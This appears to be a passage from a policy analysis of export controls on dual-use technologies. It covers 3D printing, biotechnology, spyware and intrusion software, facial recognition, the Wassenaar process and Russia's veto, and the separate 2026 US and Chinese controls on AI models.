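Missile parts require more expertise. The European manufacturer MBDA had installed 3D printers in one of its plants, but the parts still needed finishing, such as high-precision machining, and engineers had to tailor them to a specific missile. Brockmann and Kelley therefore rejected claims that anyone with a file could make such parts "at the push of a button". They thought plutonium would be harder to print than to shape conventionally, partly because the powder can ignite in air and is extremely toxic. These judgements are eight years old, and a German parliamentary committee that SIPRI cited expected machines that combine printing and finishing to help the technology mature within five to ten years. The barrier for some missile parts may therefore already be lower.

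Brockmann and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about biology in SIPRI's *BIO PLUS X* (2019). They thought that AI, robotics and 3D printing could automate steps that scientists had previously done by hand, but that most actors still lacked the expertise to make a biological weapon. SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin told Army Technology that laboratory robots could speed up the design and testing of weapons, and that AI could help make a biological agent more transmissible or virulent. A passage from the report quoted by 3D Printing Industry rated the risk from combining biotechnology with 3D printing as only "moderate".

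The 2019 judgement about expertise predates today's language models and is probably the most out of date. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why an experiment failed, which replaces some of the help an experienced colleague would give. Growing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon still takes practical skill, although laboratory robots could reduce the amount needed. In December 2025, Brockmann and Héau wrote that AI was increasingly creating new risks of biological weapons proliferation, but they did not assess how much skill a user would still need.

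### Visa screening and controls on technical assistance

Because people carry tacit knowledge with them, Bromley and Maletta recommend combining export controls with other measures, including visa screening. In 2018, the UK required postgraduates from outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland to obtain a certificate before studying certain sensitive subjects. France required security clearance for work in protected research areas, regardless of nationality. Dutch courts ruled that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation required it. UN sanctions therefore allowed the Netherlands to screen students with plausible links to North Korea's nuclear programme, but it could not screen students linked to programmes that no such sanctions covered.

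Some countries use export control law instead. German guidance lists supervising doctoral students as one way technical assistance might take place. The United States treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". It applies a similar rule abroad, so a European university that holds controlled American technology may have to keep track of its students' and employees' nationalities. This is difficult if the supplier never told the university that the technology was controlled.

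Different authorities usually handle visas and export licences, and both can miss a case. Checks for short-stay visas to the Schengen area covered illegal immigration, terrorism and crime, but not weapons proliferation. Bromley and Maletta proposed adding proliferation to these checks and having visa and licensing officials share information.

Screening also depends on recognising a risk before someone has done anything suspicious. Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's biological weapons work at Salman Pak in the late 1980s, had studied for a doctorate at the University of East Anglia. It is unclear whether Iraq sent her there to acquire expertise for weapons or found a use for it later. She researched diseases of crops such as wheat and tobacco, so a visa officer would have had little reason to turn her down.

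## How new controls are agreed, and what happens when they are not

The Wassenaar control lists normally change once a year. Any of the 42 member states can propose a new entry or an amendment. National specialists in the Experts Group then look for wording that everyone can accept. The members adopt changes by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal.

Under Wassenaar's selection criteria, a dual-use item on the control list should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Under the same criteria, the list should exclude general "commercially applied materials or components". An AI model that both armies and shops use could meet the first criterion but fail the second.

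SIPRI argues that long negotiations are often necessary because exporters have to be able to tell from the text which products need a licence, though critics often complain that this process is too slow for fast-moving technology. The process still works for less contentious items. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes that year, and removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. None of the changes named in the statement concerns AI.

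### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

After the Arab Spring of 2011, reports emerged that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. Between 2012 and 2019, Wassenaar members added five categories of these tools to the dual-use list. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) calls them "single-use" technologies, because companies design them only for police and intelligence agencies.

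One of the 2013 categories concerns intrusion software. Wassenaar defines this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device. The entries, which apply to certain types of spyware, cover systems for generating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, along with related software and technology.

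People who defend computer systems also use these techniques. A penetration tester, paid by a company to attack its network, needs tools that can get past the network's defences. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may need to send code that demonstrates the attack to the company. Companies and researchers objected that the new entries described both activities. Waiting for a licence before reporting a flaw would also leave users exposed for longer.

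In 2017, Wassenaar members added notes that exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting flaws so that someone can fix them) and responses to cyber incidents. They had not found a technical feature that separates attack code from defensive code, so they exempted particular activities. But they did not explicitly exempt penetration testing tools or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, report that companies are still unsure whether the entries cover exploits written to test a client's security when nobody discloses a flaw. One official told them the entries cover exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure. Some governments also seem to apply the entries to advanced penetration testing tools. This is defensible, because an attacker could repurpose the tools, but a company can't tell from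 the text of the entries that they are covered. The only national guidance specifically on the scope of these entries is a British notice from 2015, which predates the exemptions.

### What the surveillance controls still miss

A listed category covers only products that meet its technical standards. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that companies sold digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones and computers, without needing a licence because the tools fell short of those standards. EU member states reported only two licence applications for such tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU supply them. The low figure may mean many tools don't meet the standards. It may also reflect poor reporting, since only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

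The EU's 2021 catch-all control on surveillance tools was supposed to help with unlisted products. Bromley and Brockmann found no reports of any authority or company using it. SIPRI suggested in 2024 that exporters were unclear about how to apply it. Businesses had asked the European Commission for practical examples and case studies, but its guidelines included neither.

Hackers for hire are even harder to control. If a group breaks into a phone for a foreign client and sends back only the messages it finds, it may not have exported any controlled software. Germany controls technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported, and Switzerland regulates private security services provided abroad. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that laws other than export controls might suit these services better.

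Governments can still license the export of a listed product. Bromley and Maletta cite a report that the Greek government admitted licensing the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. They also acknowledge that licensing risks legitimising a trade that many human rights experts want to ban. They answer that licensing gives governments a record of who sells what to whom, and a basis for prosecuting companies that export without permission. This is a good reason to have controls while the trade remains legal, but it doesn't settle whether the trade should be banned.

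### Facial recognition

Facial recognition presents a different problem from spyware because it has a large civilian market. People use it to unlock phones, approve bank payments and enter workplaces. These are mostly verification tasks, in which software checks one person's face against a stored image. Police more often use facial recognition for identification, searching for a match among many people. Identification tends to be less accurate, partly because the footage is often filmed from a distance.

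SIPRI gives several examples of commercial products in military use. In 2023, the US Army reportedly hired RealNetworks to adapt its facial recognition software for a small drone used in special operations. Ukraine's armed forces have used software from Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers. Israel has reportedly used technology from Corsight AI to pick out individuals in crowds and drone footage in Gaza. Corsight AI also markets its systems to banks and shops.

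The Wassenaar lists have no specific entry for facial recognition. A version designed for a listed military drone could need a licence as military software, but an ordinary commercial version would not. SIPRI thinks a new entry is unlikely for now, partly because states fear disrupting legitimate trade.

The US Commerce Department tried to avoid this problem in July 2024, when it proposed controls on facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", together with related software, technology and components. The department wanted to stop foreign police and security agencies from using them to violate human rights. The wording would have left out the software that unlocks a phone. It would have been harder to apply to a product like the one that the company Herta markets to police forces, shops and sports venues for identifying people in crowds. The comment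 period closed in September 2024, and SIPRI had found no evidence by November 2025 that the department had adopted the proposal.

In 2016, the European Commission proposed a broader definition of surveillance items, including "biometrics", for what became the 2021 dual-use regulation. Companies and member states worried about the effect on European business, and the final text left the word out. The catch-all control therefore applies only to items specially designed for "covert surveillance". Under the EU's guidelines, surveillance is covert when a person "cannot objectively expect" it.

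The guidelines exclude surveillance cameras, but facial recognition software for analysing stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition. SIPRI finds this ambiguous, because software that uses footage from visible cameras hardly seems designed for covert surveillance. Software that matches faces in photographs secretly extracted from people's phones might need a licence, but software that compares everyone in a public square with a list of government critics probably wouldn't if the cameras were in plain view.

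The "covert" condition makes sense for spyware, which stops being useful once the target notices it, but much less sense for facial recognition. Protesters who know about the cameras may still be unable to avoid them, and the police can arrest them just as easily.

### Russia's veto and the EU's 2025 list

Russia has reportedly blocked Wassenaar entries for several emerging technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto. The other members can't easily remove Russia because, as an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024) points out, it would not vote for its own expulsion. Russia also has reasons to stay, since membership gives it status and lets it block proposals that could harm its interests.

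Governments can also list items nationally without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Germany and Spain, for example, control exports of systems that store communications data for later use by police and intelligence agencies. In January 2024, the European Commission recommended uniform EU controls on items that members of the regimes had blocked from the regimes' control lists.

The Commission followed this up in September 2025 with its annual update of the EU dual-use list, which for the first time included items that none of the four regimes had listed, such as quantum computers, 3D printing tools and semiconductor technologies. The update took effect in November. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), the Commission had not acted without international consensus since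 the 2022 invasion.

This approach may not help much with controlling facial recognition. SIPRI says that all EU member states had wanted the blocked items on the list. But some member states were among those who opposed the Commission's proposal to include biometrics, and getting around Russia's veto would not remove their opposition.

### Shared standards or separate action

SIPRI's researchers generally favour clear standards that many states share. If only a few countries control a product, buyers can get it elsewhere and manufacturers can move. Common wording also spares exporters from classifying the same product differently in each country.

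The reach of export controls on surveillance tools depends on which states adopt them. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware or other surveillance tools. States that apply the Wassenaar dual-use list are home to 95 per cent of these companies. Only 68 per cent are in a smaller group of 43 states that have promised to use export controls to prevent transfers that might enable human rights violations. The states in this group are EU members or have signed voluntary agreements such as the code of practice of the Pall Mall Process, an initiative on commercial hacking tools that France and the United Kingdom launched in 2024. Israel and India, where 16 of the 43 companies that make spyware are located, were not in the group in September 2025.

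Even so, a powerful state can achieve a good deal by itself. In November 2021, the United States added NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, to its Entity List. Bromley and Maletta write that US export controls and sanctions are widely credited with significantly affecting the companies they targeted, helped by coordination with other measures. A small country would probably have had much less influence over NSO. Relying on the United States is also risky, because its policy can change with the administration.

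As one compromise, like-minded states can adopt the same wording nationally after Wassenaar specialists have discussed it. A growing number of states did this in 2025. This approach preserves much of the benefit of a common list, although the national versions could diverge if each government amends its own.

### US and Chinese controls on AI in 2026

The two largest AI powers acted separately in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the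 result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it does not cover giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register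 exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The US action was faster and applied to particular models, but it gave other developers little idea of what would trigger another. The Chinese draft gives exporters more warning. Its exemption for public technology resembles Wassenaar's, but the simplified procedure suggests that a new open-source release could still need a licence.

The two governments also treated remote access differently. Anthropic sells access to its models without publishing the weights, so customers could no longer use the models once they were withdrawn. Under the Chinese draft, a developer could keep serving foreign customers from servers in China but might need a licence to put a copy of the model on a server abroad. This protects the model from being copied but does little to prevent foreign users from misusing it.

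### SIPRI's proposals and the objections to them

SIPRI's most modest proposal is for governments to publish guidance on when they consider an AI model or data set "required" for a listed item, or software "specially designed" for one. Governments can do this without agreement in Wassenaar, but they may publish different answers, as several have done on cloud services. General explanations may also not help much, as the EU's surveillance guidelines showed. SIPRI recommended using tabletop exercises to develop real or fictional case studies for those guidelines, and the same method would suit AI.

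SIPRI also proposes specific entries for sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, either in Wassenaar or at EU level. The entries would include technical parameters to make classification easier, but these would be difficult to choose. Accuracy would be a poor parameter for facial recognition, because banks need accurate software too. The number of faces a system can search at once might work better, but a stadium or airport could also need a high number. An entry would probably have to combine a technical threshold with the intended use, so exporters would still have to argue about purpose.

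A third option is to widen the catch-all controls on military end use to cover more high-risk destinations and users. The United Kingdom did something similar in 2022. Its controls can now apply to unlisted items for the armed forces, police or intelligence agencies of an embargoed destination, or for companies working on their behalf. It also added China to the list of embargoed destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used these controls on several types of surveillance technology.

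This approach could cover a commercial model without restricting every sale of it. But the exporter or the authority has to know who the customer is, which is hard when the customer uses an intermediary. SIPRI suggests states could go further and cover unlisted items that might be incorporated into military or security equipment. For AI, that could include very many ordinary products.

SIPRI recommends human rights due diligence for exports that remain outside the controls. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles, companies should identify the harm their business might cause, try to prevent or reduce it, and account for how they have done so. Some arms manufacturers argue that the state is responsible for assessing these risks when it issues a licence. The EU's 2024 due diligence directive partly reflects this view, because it excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once an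 authority has approved the export. Austria, Ireland and Mexico have argued that a company's responsibilities continue even when it has a licence.

That dispute matters less for most facial recognition software, which needs no licence. The larger weakness of due diligence is that the UN principles are not binding, and a company that wants a sale has a reason to believe its customer's assurances. Due diligence is therefore useful alongside export controls, but it is a weak substitute for them.

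All these proposals would be easier to apply if states agreed on which military uses of AI should lead them to refuse an export. Treaties and the regimes give officials clear guidance on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For conventional weapons, officials have general criteria on human rights and the laws of war, but SIPRI finds no agreed standard for military AI. It suggests that states specify which uses should trigger controls or particularly strict treatment, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

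Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on a rule, and those that want them have little reason to accept one. A rule limited to fully autonomous weapons would not cover systems that advise a human commander. Israel's army has reportedly used one such system, called Lavender, to help choose targets in Gaza. An official deciding whether to license the export of a similar system would still have to judge, case by case, how likely the buyer was to break the laws of war.
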